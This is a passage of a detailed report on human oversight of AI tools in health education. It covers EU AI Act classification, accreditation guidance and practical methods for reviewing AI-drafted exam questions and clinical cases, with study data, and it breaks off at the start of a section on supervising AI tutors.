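Suppose a nursing school uses an AI tutor to drill students in drug calculations, and only the student sees its explanations of each mistake. Under the draft's reasoning, the tutor falls outside the high-risk class. The next year, the tutor also produces a report at the end of each unit, with a grade and a list of strengths and weaknesses, and lecturers consult these reports when they decide final marks. The tutor now closely resembles a learning assistant that the Commission classes as high-risk, so the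 school needs trained overseers, logs and a way to override the output, even if the explanations have not changed.

A tool is not classed as high-risk just because it sends reports to teachers. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives the example of a learning companion for students with autism, dyslexia or ADHD. Its output helps the teacher adapt lessons, but nobody uses it to set grades, so the tool is not high-risk.

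| Tool | High-risk in the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation trainer whose feedback only students use | No | It plays no part in grading |
| System that analyses exams and proposes grades | Yes | It affects a summative assessment |
| Tool that recommends a course level for new students | Yes | It affects the level of education they receive |
| Camera and keystroke monitoring during a certification exam | Yes | It looks for prohibited behaviour in a test |
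| Plagiarism check on homework | No | It does not monitor a test |
| Checker that suggests clearer wording for an exam a teacher wrote | Exempt | It improves finished human work |
| Calculator that averages a year's marks | Exempt | It performs a narrow procedural task |

The exemptions in the last two rows come from Article 6(3), which also exempts systems that only do preparatory work and systems that detect patterns or deviations in earlier human decisions. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting how a student will perform. The European Commission expects education systems on the list to profile people often.

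The draft also states that a developer cannot escape the high-risk class simply by adding a requirement for human involvement, because the intended use alone decides whether a system is on the list. A company that sells an automatic essay marker therefore has to meet the high-risk rules even if its contract obliges lecturers to approve every mark. This reading is sensible, given how often reviewers accept a machine's suggestions. The draft also stops developers from avoiding the rules by splitting a product. If an AI tutor and a separate reporting module jointly influence a grade, the Commission treats them as one system.

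The developer defines a system's intended use, but a school can change it. For example, a developer may sell an AI tutor for practice only, and a course director may later count its scores towards the final mark. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the developer's duties. These include writing technical documentation, which few nursing schools could do. A course director should therefore ask what the developer intended the tool for before using its scores in any grade.

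These rules do not cover students who use a chatbot on their own initiative, unless the use leads to a recognised qualification. The Act's oversight duties will therefore not apply to much of the use reported in student surveys. They can apply to continuing education for qualified staff, because the draft counts adult and continuing education institutions as educational institutions. Tools that train teachers are not covered by the education list, but they may be covered by the separate employment list.

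The examples also omit a case that matters in health education, a model that writes examination questions from scratch. The exemption for the exam checker would not apply, because it depends on a teacher having written the exam. The Commission does exempt a tool that suggests questions for judging whether a student is ready for a course, because it considers this preparatory work. By analogy, AI-written questions that a lecturer reviews and selects are probably exempt, but a school cannot be sure until the guidelines are final.

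An AI-simulated patient in a graded examination is harder to classify. If it only plays the patient while a human examiner scores the student, it arguably evaluates nobody and may not be high-risk. But it can still change who passes if it reveals a key symptom to one candidate but not to another. A tool's legal class is therefore an unreliable guide to how much oversight it needs.

### Tools that steer learning

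Many AI tutors select what a student does next. After several wrong answers about insulin, for example, a tutor might send the student back to an easier module. The Act's entry on evaluating learning outcomes expressly includes cases where the outcomes are used to steer a person's learning. Read literally, that entry could cover almost any adaptive tutor.

The European Commission's draft guidelines are narrower. The Commission acknowledges that an evaluation may be used to steer students automatically towards remedial or more advanced material, but it limits the high-risk class to evaluations based on summative assessment. It says that systems which adjust the difficulty of course material to a student's performance should stay outside the class, because they support learning and generally make no final decisions about a person's education.

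The draft treats a tool as high-risk if it assigns students to particular courses or programmes within an institution, or recommends to staff whether a student belongs in a beginner, intermediate or advanced class. The insulin tutor would therefore be high-risk if it decided who could enter an advanced pharmacology course, but not if it only changed the order of exercises within a course.

A tutor that blocks students from the next required module until they reach a set score falls between the two. The score produces no grade, but it can delay progression. A court could give the Act's words about steering more weight than the Commission does, so a cautious school would treat such a tool as high-risk or let a lecturer decide who moves on. Even then, the score would still influence the lecturer's decision.

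### Scoring empathy from a voice or face

The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition in education institutions, and human oversight does not make a banned use lawful. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. It may cover tools that tell students how empathetic they sounded, which appeal to health programmes because communication with patients is a large part of health education.

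The ban covers systems that infer a person's emotions, and the Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or voice. It therefore covers a tool that infers from a student's tone of voice that they were cold or anxious. It probably does not cover a tool that checks a transcript for whether the student acknowledged the patient's fear, because that tool works from words. Counting how often a student interrupts also measures behaviour without inferring a feeling. Some products combine these methods in a single "empathy score", so a school should ask the developer what goes into it.

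The ban on emotion recognition has an exception for medical or safety reasons, but teaching medicine is probably not a medical reason. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices appear to leave some room for role play, provided that the results cannot affect a student's evaluation or certification. A voluntary rehearsal with a simulated patient might therefore qualify, but a graded communication exam would not. The Commission points out that a lawful emotion recognition tool may still be high-risk, because the Act separately lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use.

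### What the ACCME requires in continuing education

The most specific demands for human review in health education come from the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME), an American body that accredits organisations running courses for practising doctors. Its *Guidance on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 30 January 2026, encourages these providers to experiment with AI. It suggests using AI to find gaps in clinicians' knowledge, draft and adapt content, write wrong answer options for quizzes and summarise course evaluations. It then mixes steps providers "must" take with steps they "should" take or consider.

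| Subject | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Keep bias and commercial influence out of AI-assisted content; base content on current evidence; stay in control of it and fully responsible for it; let only people without relevant financial ties decide how to use AI | |
| Disclosure | | Tell learners when AI helped to make the material, which tool and version, for what purpose, and who verified the output and how |
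| Fixed material | Have named, qualified people review and approve it before release; check for errors and hallucinations; screen for bias and stereotypes; record who reviewed what and when | Have identified, experienced clinicians confirm that it is accurate, valid, unbiased and reliable |
| Real-time output | Put the system and its underlying processes and architecture under rigorous oversight by identified, experienced clinicians | Confirm that outputs are accurate, valid, unbiased and reliable; remind learners that AI makes mistakes and that clinicians remain responsible for clinical decisions |
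| Privacy | | Get consent before sharing learners' data; keep patient details out of tools that do not meet privacy requirements; remove names from performance data before sharing it |
| Risky uses | | Generally avoid treatment recommendations without clinical validation, sensitive data in public tools, automatic quiz answers that learners can see, and automated analysis that bypasses checks |
| Governance | | Consider naming responsible people, listing approved tools, training staff, piloting new tools and logging their use |
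| Security | | Ask teachers before uploading their unpublished material; consider closed systems and routine audits |

Some instructions do not use the word "must". On independence, for example, the ACCME tells accredited education providers to screen AI output for promotional language and document the steps they took. These instructions follow directly from the "must" statements above them, so providers would be unwise to treat them as optional.

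The "must" statements probably vary in force too. Those on independence repeat the ACCME's existing standards on commercial influence, which bind every accredited education provider whether or not it uses AI. Those requiring named reviewers and clinical oversight of live systems are specific to AI. The guidance describes them as accreditation-related requirements but does not specify the consequences for a provider that ignores them. An accredited provider would do best to assume that the ACCME can ask for the review records at its next accreditation.

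The ACCME asks for a full review of fixed material before release. To show that a set of slides on anticoagulants was reviewed, a provider needs a reviewer's name, a date and a version number. But a lecturer who approved 300 questions in one afternoon could supply all three. The guidance requires a qualified reviewer, but it does not limit the size of a batch or require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

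For real-time output, the ACCME applies the duty to the system that produces the answers rather than to each answer. It does not define "rigorous oversight", so clinicians might test the system with difficult questions before launch, read a weekly sample of conversations, check which documents it retrieves, or do all three. Because the ACCME refers to "processes and architecture", reading answers alone is probably not enough. If the tool is retrieval-augmented, someone should presumably also know which guidelines it searches and when they were last updated. Experienced clinicians may need an engineer's help with that.

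### Accreditation standards that barely mention AI

Accreditors of degree programmes have written much less about AI in teaching. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits MD programmes in the United States. Accreditation is formally voluntary, but most states require it before they license a school's graduates. The LCME's *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026), which takes effect on 1 July 2027, mentions AI only in element 7.2. That element requires the curriculum to cover the appropriate use of AI in diagnosis and patient management. A school could meet it with a good course on diagnostic software, without supervising its own AI tutor.

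But the general standards apply to teaching whatever tools a school uses, and several of them amount to oversight duties:

- A faculty committee is responsible for the content of the curriculum and for its teaching and assessment methods, and must keep them under review. AI-written cases and AI tutors in required courses therefore fall within its remit.
- Faculty members with appropriate expertise set the standards that students must reach, so a school cannot leave the pass mark to a model.
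- The assessment system must include direct observation of students. A school that relied only on scores from simulated patients would not comply.
- Before a decision that affects a student's status, such as dismissal, the school must disclose the evidence and let the student respond. The student can appeal against an adverse decision. If an AI-generated score formed part of the evidence, the student would be entitled to know.
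- The school needs enough faculty with the qualifications and time to deliver the curriculum.

The last of these comes closest to requiring time for review, though an inspector would have to infer that requirement. Elsewhere, the standards do not rule out AI. For instance, students must receive formal feedback by the midpoint of a course, but the LCME does not specify that a person must write it.

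The next edition will probably change little. The LCME's *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2027), a draft due to take effect in July 2028, again mentions AI only as something to teach. It adds that people responsible for supervising and assessing students in required courses must hold a faculty appointment, which would make it harder to leave assessment to software with no person in charge. It also drops the separate element on faculty setting standards of achievement. Summative assessment must be "transparent" rather than "fair", although appeals must still be fair.

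Regulators outside medicine also rely on general duties. The Health and Care Professions Council regulates physiotherapists, paramedics and other allied health professionals in the UK. Its 2017 standards of education and training do not mention AI, but they require assessments to measure learners' progress objectively, fairly and reliably. A physiotherapy programme that used AI to mark reflective essays would have to show that the marks met that requirement.

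General duties like these do not go out of date with each new model, but a school may never notice that they apply. For example, a curriculum committee that checks each new textbook may not think to check an AI tutor that the IT department bought.

### Principles that schools may choose to follow

Professional associations have published most of the guidance that schools cite, and it is advisory. The AAMC, which co-sponsors the LCME, offers medical schools seven "foundational yet flexible" principles in its *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They cover human-centred use, transparency, equal access, training for educators, interdisciplinary curricula, privacy, and monitoring and evaluation. ChatGPT wrote the first draft in September 2024, the first final version followed more than three months later, and the current version dates from July 2025.

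Two of the AAMC's principles concern oversight. The first is that human judgement remains essential in deciding how to use the tools, and the second is that schools should evaluate the tools frequently in the setting where they use them. The second is more useful because it rules out relying on a vendor's test results. The AAMC adds, on a page about applying the first principle, that educators must be able to evaluate AI output critically and that basic AI literacy is not enough. It recommends keeping a "human in the loop" because this builds trust. That is a weak reason, since a human who misses most errors can also build trust.

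The Council of Deans of Health (2026), which represents more than 100 UK university and college faculties of nursing, midwifery and the allied health professions, describes its eight principles as "guiding, not mandatory". It expects faculties to read them alongside their regulators' requirements. One principle states that human oversight is essential in any use of AI in healthcare education. This is broader than any oversight requirement in the EU AI Act, since it covers a lecturer's quiz as well as a final exam, but it does not specify who should oversee what, or how.

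The principles may be so general because of how the Council wrote them. A working group from nine institutions compared the results of a workshop, a literature review and a consultation with AI experts. It kept the points on which these agreed or added to one another, and excluded those on which they conflicted. People who agree that oversight is essential tend to disagree about how many hours it should take and whose budget pays for them, so this method will exclude such details. The Council did collect 19 examples from its members to illustrate the principles.

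The German Society of Radiation Oncology (DEGRO) went into more detail for a single specialty. *DEGRO consensus framework for undergraduate radiation therapy teaching in Germany* (Linde, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 meeting in Berlin of 25 delegates from 22 of the country's 36 university radiation oncology departments. Formal votes needed at least 75% agreement. The framework allows teachers to use AI to draft practice cases. They may also use it to draft exam questions or marking schemes if people plan what the exam covers and control its quality. Students may use AI to structure and summarise what they are learning.

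The framework also sets boundaries it calls non-negotiable. Nobody may enter patients' personal data into generative AI tools or use medical content without checking its sources and context. Users must disclose AI use where relevant, and a human keeps final responsibility for teaching and assessment decisions. Before any use, teachers ask whether the data are non-sensitive, whether the use is transparent and whether a subject expert has validated the content.

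The DEGRO framework uses strong language, but it is a white paper and binds no department. Linde and colleagues acknowledge that students did not help design it and that nobody has yet tested it across institutions. Its three questions are easy to remember, but a busy lecturer can answer "yes" to the last one after a skim.

Other advisory documents focus on dividing up responsibility. They include the model policies of the American Association of Colleges of Osteopathic Medicine and a matrix from IACAI, an international advisory committee on AI. A school can make this advice binding on its staff by writing it into policy, but it can enforce only specific rules. It would struggle to prove that a lecturer had broken a rule that "human oversight is essential", but a lecturer who pasted a patient's name and scan report into a public chatbot would clearly have broken DEGRO's rule.

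## Checking AI-generated teaching material before students see it

Most rules and guidelines let the school decide what a reviewer does with a draft. Exam questions and written cases need many of the same checks, but they tend to have errors in different places, so it helps to follow one of each through review.

### Reviewing an exam question

Suppose a pharmacology lecturer asks a model for a question about prescribing in kidney disease. The draft describes a 64-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who takes 1 g of metformin twice a day. Her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which measures how well the kidneys filter blood, has fallen to 26. Students must choose what her doctor should do: continue the dose, halve it, stop metformin, replace metformin with linagliptin, or give metformin by injection. The draft marks "halve the dose" as correct and cites a journal article.

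The lecturer hides the marked answer, answers the question, and then looks it up in a current source, such as the drug's official product information. European and American product information both rule out metformin below an eGFR of 30, so the woman should stop taking it. The model's answer, to halve her dose, would be right for a patient with slightly better kidney function, such as an eGFR of 38, where the European limit is 1 g a day. A lecturer working from memory might well accept it.

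The answer key needs a separate check, because a question can have every fact right and still have two defensible answers. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 questions from GPT-4o with 100 from human experts, all written for an emergency medicine examination in Hong Kong in August 2024. Reviewers found that 11 of the AI questions had more than one correct answer or none, compared with one of the human questions. The metformin draft has this fault too. Replacing metformin with linagliptin also means stopping metformin, and linagliptin needs no dose change in kidney disease, so a good student could argue for either option.

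Each wrong option should tempt a student who holds a particular misconception. "Halve the dose" does this well once the answer key is correct, because it tempts students who only partly remember the thresholds, but "Give it by injection" will tempt almost nobody. *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (Sze, Lim and colleagues, 2026) advises editors to look for implausible options, grammatical patterns that give the answer away, options of a different kind from the correct one, and nearly correct options so broad that a knowledgeable candidate might choose them. An editor who can't name the misconception behind a wrong option should rewrite or remove that option.

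Next, the lecturer searches for the cited article and reads the passage that is supposed to support the answer. If the article does not exist, the lecturer replaces the reference and also checks the explanation more closely, because the model presumably wrote that without a source too.

Finally, the lecturer compares the question with the learning objectives. The question should test something the course has taught, at the right level, and should not repeat one already in the bank. Reviewers in Hong Kong judged 14 of the AI questions and one of the human questions to be at the wrong level for the examination. They also classed 84 of the AI questions as testing recall or understanding rather than application or analysis, compared with 56 of the human ones. The reviewers knew which questions came from the model, which may have made them stricter with the AI questions.

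After correcting the answer key and replacing two options, the lecturer reads the whole question again, because a new option can easily be a second right answer.

### Reviewing a written case

Suppose a model drafts a case about a 61-year-old man with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) who arrives at hospital drowsy and short of breath. His blood gas results show a pH of 7.40, a carbon dioxide pressure of 60 mmHg and a bicarbonate of 24 mmol/L.

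Each of these numbers is believable, but no patient could have all three. In CHEST Physician's *From chalkboards to chatbots* (2026), Richard Schwartzstein of Harvard Medical School warns that laboratory and blood gas values in AI-drafted cases are not always right. A reviewer can check these with the standard equation that links them:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate ÷ (0.03 × carbon dioxide pressure))

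The equation gives a pH of 6.1 + log₁₀(24 ÷ 1.8), or about 7.22. A pH of 7.40 is normal, but at 7.22 with high carbon dioxide, staff would consider supporting the man's breathing with a mask, so the error changes what students should do.

The case also omits how much oxygen the man was breathing when staff took the sample and whether he is allergic to penicillin. *Guiding student use of generative AI in undergraduate pharmacology* describes how a case about drugs can look plausible while omitting the fact that makes a drug safe or unsafe, such as kidney function or pregnancy in a patient with high blood pressure. Such a case may train students to answer too quickly. One way to find omissions is to list what you would want to know before treating the patient and only then read the draft. If a case withholds facts on purpose, the teacher's notes should include them.

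Longer cases need to be checked for consistency between stages. In *Generative AI–Assisted Progressive-Disclosure Case-Based Learning for Clinical Reasoning in Occupational Medicine*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) had reviewers look for contradictions between a worker's exposure to a poison, the symptoms, the test results and the course of the disease. They also compared every diagnostic threshold with the Chinese national standards.

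Stereotypes are harder to judge from a single case. A man who is unemployed, drinks and ignores medical advice is a realistic patient, so the reviewer should look across the whole set and check who drinks, who misses doses and who is the doctor. *AI-supported case-based learning in medical education* describes a project in Singapore and Mexico in which ChatGPT's early cases contained stereotypes. Adding cultural, religious and economic details made them more inclusive. Removing every personal detail would be a poor remedy, because a patient's job or housing often matters clinically. Material written by people needs the same check. In Hong Kong, reviewers marked three of the human-written questions for inappropriate language, sexism or racism, and none of the AI-generated ones.

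An AI-generated chest X-ray in a teaching case doesn't come from a real patient, so there is no confirmed diagnosis to compare it with. A specialist should describe what the image shows before reading the caption. Xie and colleagues report that AI-generated pictures of the front of the eye worked best for diseases with distinctive visible features and were useful for early-stage trainees. A real image used with permission is safer for subtle findings.

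### Approving the material and keeping a record

For cases used in practical examinations, *Ten tips for utilizing AI to generate high quality OSCE stations* recommends that a subject expert first check clinical accuracy and fit with local practice. Someone then compares the case with the blueprint, the plan of what the examination covers, and an independent colleague can review it after that. This order avoids wasting effort on fitting a case to the blueprint when its medicine is wrong.

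The course director or examination board should approve one specific version. If anyone later asks the model to shorten the case, the review starts again, because the model may also change a dose or test result.

Accredited continuing education in the United States must already record who reviewed what and when, under the ACCME's guidance. For the metformin question, a useful record might look like this:

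| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Origin | Model and version, date, full instructions, documents supplied |
| Source checked | Product information for metformin, with its revision date |
| Faults found | Wrong key; two defensible answers; one implausible option; reference not found |
| Changes | New key, two new options, new reference |
| Reviewers | Two names, their specialties, dates and minutes spent |
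| Decision | Approved for practice tests; review again in a year or when the guidance changes |

When a guideline changes, a school with records like these can find every question that depends on it. The school can also see which faults recur and adjust its instructions to the model. Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, could not tell how much reviewers' changes had affected the difficulty of their questions because they had not documented every revision. Su and colleagues, by contrast, had reviewers log each kind of error and the time they spent on every draft.

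### How many drafts reviewers reject or correct

Anschuetz and colleagues used GPT-4o to draft questions for the Swiss national examination in obstetrics and gynaecology. After a first screening, a board of about 15 specialists judged them alongside new questions from human experts, without knowing which were which. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology* (Ould Ismail, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 19 pathology educators assessed questions for weekly teaching sessions at an American hospital.

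| Study | Model and date | Drafts | Result of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2024 | 100 questions | 6% contained factual errors, against 4% of human questions |
| Ould Ismail and colleagues | GPT-4, 2024–25 | 260 questions | 41.5% kept unchanged, 33.1% edited, 25.4% discarded |
| Anschuetz and colleagues | GPT-4o, published 2026 | 90 questions | 45 passed screening; the board approved 23 (26%) |
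| Su and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, 2024–25 | 25 cases | All needed expert correction |

Reviewers reject questions for reasons other than errors, so a rejection rate doesn't measure how many questions contain errors. Of the 66 questions the pathologists rejected, 28 were too easy, too difficult or too obscure, and only 14 had technical faults such as a missing correct answer. In Switzerland, the most common reason for rejection at the first screening was that a question required too little reasoning, followed by structural flaws such as wrong options that nobody would choose. Questions that reviewers edit and keep can also start with serious errors. One pathologist kept a question after noting that its answer was "totally incorrect as initially written". Most of the pathology questions had only one reviewer, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

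Requiring AI-drafted questions to be free of errors would hold them to a standard that human-written questions don't meet. The Swiss board approved 15 of the 25 specialist-written questions (60%), although the specialists had already revised one another's work in a workshop. The same examination reused 94 previously approved questions from an established bank, and the organisers had to drop five of them afterwards for factual or formal reasons.

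Error rates have fallen as models have improved. Law and colleagues cite studies of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in which 30% to 40% of questions contained errors, though some of those researchers also gave the model weaker instructions. GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are old models by late 2026, and current ones probably make fewer factual mistakes. A department can estimate its own error rate by having two specialists thoroughly review a random sample of new drafts.

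### How the questions work when students answer them

A question can pass every check before an examination and still be of little use in it, so examiners look at two figures once students have answered it. Difficulty is the share of students who get it right. Discrimination measures whether students who do well overall are more likely to get it right than those who do badly. It ranges from −1 to 1, and many examiners want at least 0.2 or 0.3.

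*Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 questions from GPT-4o and 20 from a lecturer on medical students in Bonn in June 2025. The table below shows its results and those of the other studies that tested both kinds of question. Discrimination figures can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the studies calculated them differently.

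| Study and model | People tested | Answered correctly, AI / human | Discrimination, AI / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and colleagues, GPT-4o | 24 doctors | 78% / 69% | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Laupichler and colleagues, GPT-4o | 145 students | 77% / 48% | 0.29 / 0.30 |
| Anschuetz and colleagues, GPT-4o | 304 doctors | 85% / 74% | Juniors 0.24 / 0.19; seniors 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Sze and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.1 | 73 doctors | 64% / 70% | 0.09 / 0.18 |

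GPT-4o's questions were easier in all three studies. In Bonn, a neurophysiologist had checked the AI questions only for accuracy and found all 20 correct. If reviewers check only accuracy, a department can therefore end up with an examination that is accurate but much too easy.

Sze and colleagues used a newer model and tested the questions in Singapore in early 2026. Educators gave ChatGPT-5.1 a sample question and a writing guide, then edited its drafts in one structured round. The doctors found the AI questions slightly harder than the human ones and rated them just as clear and relevant. But stronger candidates did worse than weaker ones on six of the 30 AI questions and three of the 30 human ones, which often means that the wording is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. With so few questions, the overall difference in discrimination could be due to chance. *Assessing the Utility of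 AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* (2026) reports a difference in the same direction. In its paediatrics test of 159 students, 56% of the AI questions and 26% of the human ones fell below a discrimination of 0.2.

Other tests found no such gap. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports no significant difference in difficulty or discrimination between AI-generated and human-written questions in a set of 48 on medical imaging. That sample is too small to prove that they are equally good, but the result suggests that careful experts can get useful questions out of a model.

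Reviewers seem to fix the wrong options less well than other parts of a question. After the Swiss board's review, six of the 11 AI questions in the standard one-answer format still had no wrong option that at least 5% of senior candidates chose, compared with two of the 11 new expert questions and five of the 56 from the question bank. Reviewers know the answer, so it is hard for them to guess what would tempt someone who doesn't.

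Sze and colleagues recommend trying questions out in practice tests first, because student answers show how well each question separates strong students from weak ones. Educators then accept, revise, set aside or retire each question before it can count towards a grade. A practice question that separates students poorly can still teach them something if its facts and explanation are right.

### The cardiology scenario study

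Thessaloniki's medical school ran the most direct comparison of an AI-drafted interactive case with a human-written one. *Perceived Ratings of AI-Generated and Expert-Reviewed … Virtual Cardiology Patient Scenarios* (Bantidos, Dafli and colleagues, 2026) reports that 131 fifth-year students each worked through one of two heart attack scenarios on their phones in October 2025. Software assigned the scenarios at random, and students did not know that AI had written one of them. A team of five, including professors of cardiology and emergency medicine, wrote one scenario, and GPT-5 wrote the other from the same plan. Both had 16 decision points.

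The same two professors reviewed the AI scenario in two rounds, checking the clinical sequence, the options at each decision and the feedback students would see. The team chose not to rewrite the text by hand, so it made every correction by giving GPT-5 further instructions. The team did not save the full conversation and later had to reconstruct its instructions, so nobody can repeat the process exactly.

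Students rated the scenarios from 1 to 5. They rated the AI scenario higher for realism (4.11 against 3.81) and lower for mental effort (3.03 against 3.67). Its advantage in how much they felt they had learned was borderline (3.86 against 3.64), and the difference in engagement (4.28 against 4.16) was not significant.

These ratings show that students will accept a reviewed AI scenario and find it coherent, which matters because they tend not to use practice material they dislike. But a student who doesn't know the right dose of an anticoagulant can't mark a scenario down for giving the wrong one, and no independent educator rated the accuracy of the finished versions. Lower effort may mean that the scenario was clearer or that it was easier. Because there was only one scenario of each kind, the differences may also be due more to the particular patient than to who wrote the case. Two professors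 corrected the AI scenario, so the results don't apply to unreviewed output.

A trial that measured test scores was less encouraging. In late 2025, Zuo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records*, gave medical students and junior doctors in China five surgical cases. Clinicians wrote one set from real patients' records, and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a matching set from the same records. All three professors reviewing the cases had to approve each pair. In a ten-question test straight afterwards, the 194 people who used the AI cases averaged 4.61, and the 192 who used the clinicians' cases averaged 4.95.

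The researchers had decided before the trial to accept the AI cases as no worse if they could rule out a shortfall of more than half a point. They could not, because the plausible range ran from a full point worse to a third of a point better. Satisfaction was almost the same in both groups (4.30 and 4.22 out of 5), but a school that asked only about satisfaction would have missed differences in the two most complex cases. Participants rated the AI versions of these cases about half a point less realistic and scored slightly lower on the accompanying questions.

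Su and colleagues found that students who used AI-assisted cases scored higher on a case analysis than a comparison group (88.4 against 82.5). However, the AI-assisted cases revealed information in stages, while the comparison group received everything at once, so the format may explain the difference.

### Time saved once review is counted

Law and colleagues have the clearest breakdown of the work. Producing 100 questions took 24.5 person-hours with GPT-4o and 96 without it:

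| Task | With GPT-4o (hours) | Human writers (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and instructions | 2.5 | 2 |
| Writing | 2 | 71 |
| Review | 15 | 17 |
| Corrections and editing | 5 | 6 |

Almost all the time saved was in writing. Review took nearly as long as before, so its share of the work rose from less than a fifth to more than half. A department that expects AI to cut the work by three-quarters and reduces review hours by the same proportion would be cutting time that reviewers still need.

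Savings on written cases look smaller. *A scoping review of the use of generative artificial intelligence tools* cites a project in which drafting clinical scenarios took 576 person-minutes with AI and 1,190 without, and cost £652 instead of £1,530. In Thessaloniki, the scenario written with AI took half a day including review, while the one written without it took a weekend day and two afternoons. The team estimated these times from memory and did not count person-hours, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

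The saving also depends on how many drafts are approved. The Swiss organisers needed 90 drafts to get 23 approved questions. GPT-4o kept producing questions on familiar topics and could not produce suitable ones in some areas, such as sexual medicine, so staff had to request neglected topics one by one. They had also decided not to give the model the confidential examination blueprint.

### How many errors get through

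Suppose a department has 200 AI-drafted questions and 10% of them contain an error. The 10% is a round number for illustration, not an estimate for any current model. The set then contains 20 faulty questions. A reviewer who catches 80% of them finds 16 and leaves 4. A second reviewer of equal skill who works independently would miss a fifth of those 4, leaving 0.8, or about 1:

200 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.8

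This is an average over many such sets. Each faulty question has a 4% chance of getting past both reviewers, so the chance that the reviewers catch all 20 is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. In the other 56% or so of sets, students will see at least one faulty question.

A second review helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same kind of error. Suppose three of the 20 faulty questions rely on a guideline that changed last month, and neither reviewer knows about the change. Each reviewer still catches 16 of the 20, missing those three and one other. The second reviewer will probably catch the other question the first one missed, but the three outdated questions will reach students. The second review cuts the number of errors from 4 to about 3, when it should have cut it to 1.

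A department can make its reviewers more independent by choosing people with different backgrounds, such as a pharmacist and a ward nurse, and by not showing the second reviewer the first one's comments. Checking every answer against a source with a publication date helps even more, because both reviewers would then see if an answer relied on an outdated guideline.

Catching 80% is also optimistic for a hurried reviewer. The physicians who edited AI-drafted replies to patients caught roughly 30% of the planted errors. At that rate, one reviewer would miss 14 of the 20 faulty questions, and two would miss about 10 between them. Giving the first reviewer enough time may therefore help more than adding a second who is just as rushed. In Hong Kong, review took nine person-minutes per question, so a set of 200 would take 30 hours. If a department doesn't have time to do that twice, it should keep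 the second review for graded examinations and questions about doses or emergencies.

### Whether a second AI can do part of the checking

Software can take over some of this work. *AI-generated multiple-choice questions in health science education* suggests automatic checks for bias, ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and overlap with existing questions before a person reads the draft. A program can also do tasks that people find tedious and do badly, such as comparing a new question with thousands in a bank, finding unexplained abbreviations, recalculating a blood gas result or looking up whether a cited article exists.

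There is some evidence that a model can also find errors of substance. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser et al., 2026) describes a project in which GPT-4 wrote hints for students and then reviewed them. The model marked 14% of the hints as inaccurate or wrong for the students' level, and human reviewers found no further errors. In an earlier project with GPT-3.5, human reviewers discarded 25% to 47% of the hints, depending on the topic. Neither project involved health education, and both models are now obsolete. The human reviewers in the GPT-4 project may also have read less carefully because they knew that the hints had already passed a check.

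An AI check may not help if it makes the human reviewer less careful. A reviewer who catches 80% of faulty questions would miss 4 of the 20. If a second model removed half of the 20 first, the same reviewer would miss only 2. But if the reviewer relaxed and caught only 60% of the remaining 10, 4 would get through, as many as without the AI check.

It is sensible to have a model from a different company answer every question without seeing the answer key, and to have a specialist review any question where its answer differs from the key. Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because different models tend to make similar mistakes. The human reviewer should therefore finish reading the questions before seeing the second model's results, and no question should be marked "AI-checked".

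### Telling learners that AI helped

Students usually won't know that AI drafted their teaching material unless the school tells them. In the imaging test, candidates did no better than chance at picking out the AI questions. *Can students identify AI* (2026) reports that fifth-year students at Saarland University in Germany did only moderately better than chance.

In *To Use or Not to Use*, Gao, Zhang and Chen (2026) analysed a survey of students in several countries and subjects. Of the 123 students who gave usable answers about what worried them in lecturers' use of AI, 34 mentioned quality, including unchecked or invented content. Another 46 worried that teaching and learning would suffer if lecturers relied on AI too much. A notice naming the person who checked the material addresses the concern about quality better than a label that says only "AI-generated".

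Labelling questions only as AI-generated can make students more critical of them without helping them tell good questions from bad. In an experiment in Bonn, Laupichler and colleagues told students that one block of questions came from a lecturer and the other from ChatGPT, but each block contained ten questions from each source. Students rated the wording of questions labelled as ChatGPT's lower, whether ChatGPT or the lecturer had written them.

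A more useful notice on the COPD case would name the model that drafted it, the clinician who checked it, the guideline they checked it against, the date of the check, and an address for reporting mistakes. Students who notice that the case contradicts their textbook would then have a reason to suspect the case and someone to ask. For a graded examination, the school can explain its use of AI in the course handbook, so candidates don't spend the examination wondering which questions came from a model.

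Disclosing the use of AI cannot make up for a poor review. Students cannot tell from a notice on a set of 200 questions which four are wrong. A student who sees the uncorrected metformin question under the heading "drafted with AI" will probably still learn to halve the dose.

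## Supervising tutors and simulated patients that respond to students directly

A lecturer can correct a faulty question about metformin before any student sees it, but when a student asks an AI tutor about the drug, the answer appears within seconds and no lecturer has read it.

AI tutors and simulated patients give too many answers for staff to approve each one in advance. *Integrating AI-Enabled Interactive Case-Based Learning in a Preclinical Neurosciences Course* (Kaplan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Harvard course in which 172 medical students asked simulated patients 23,310 questions. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each answer would need about 194 hours, and students would have to wait for every reply.

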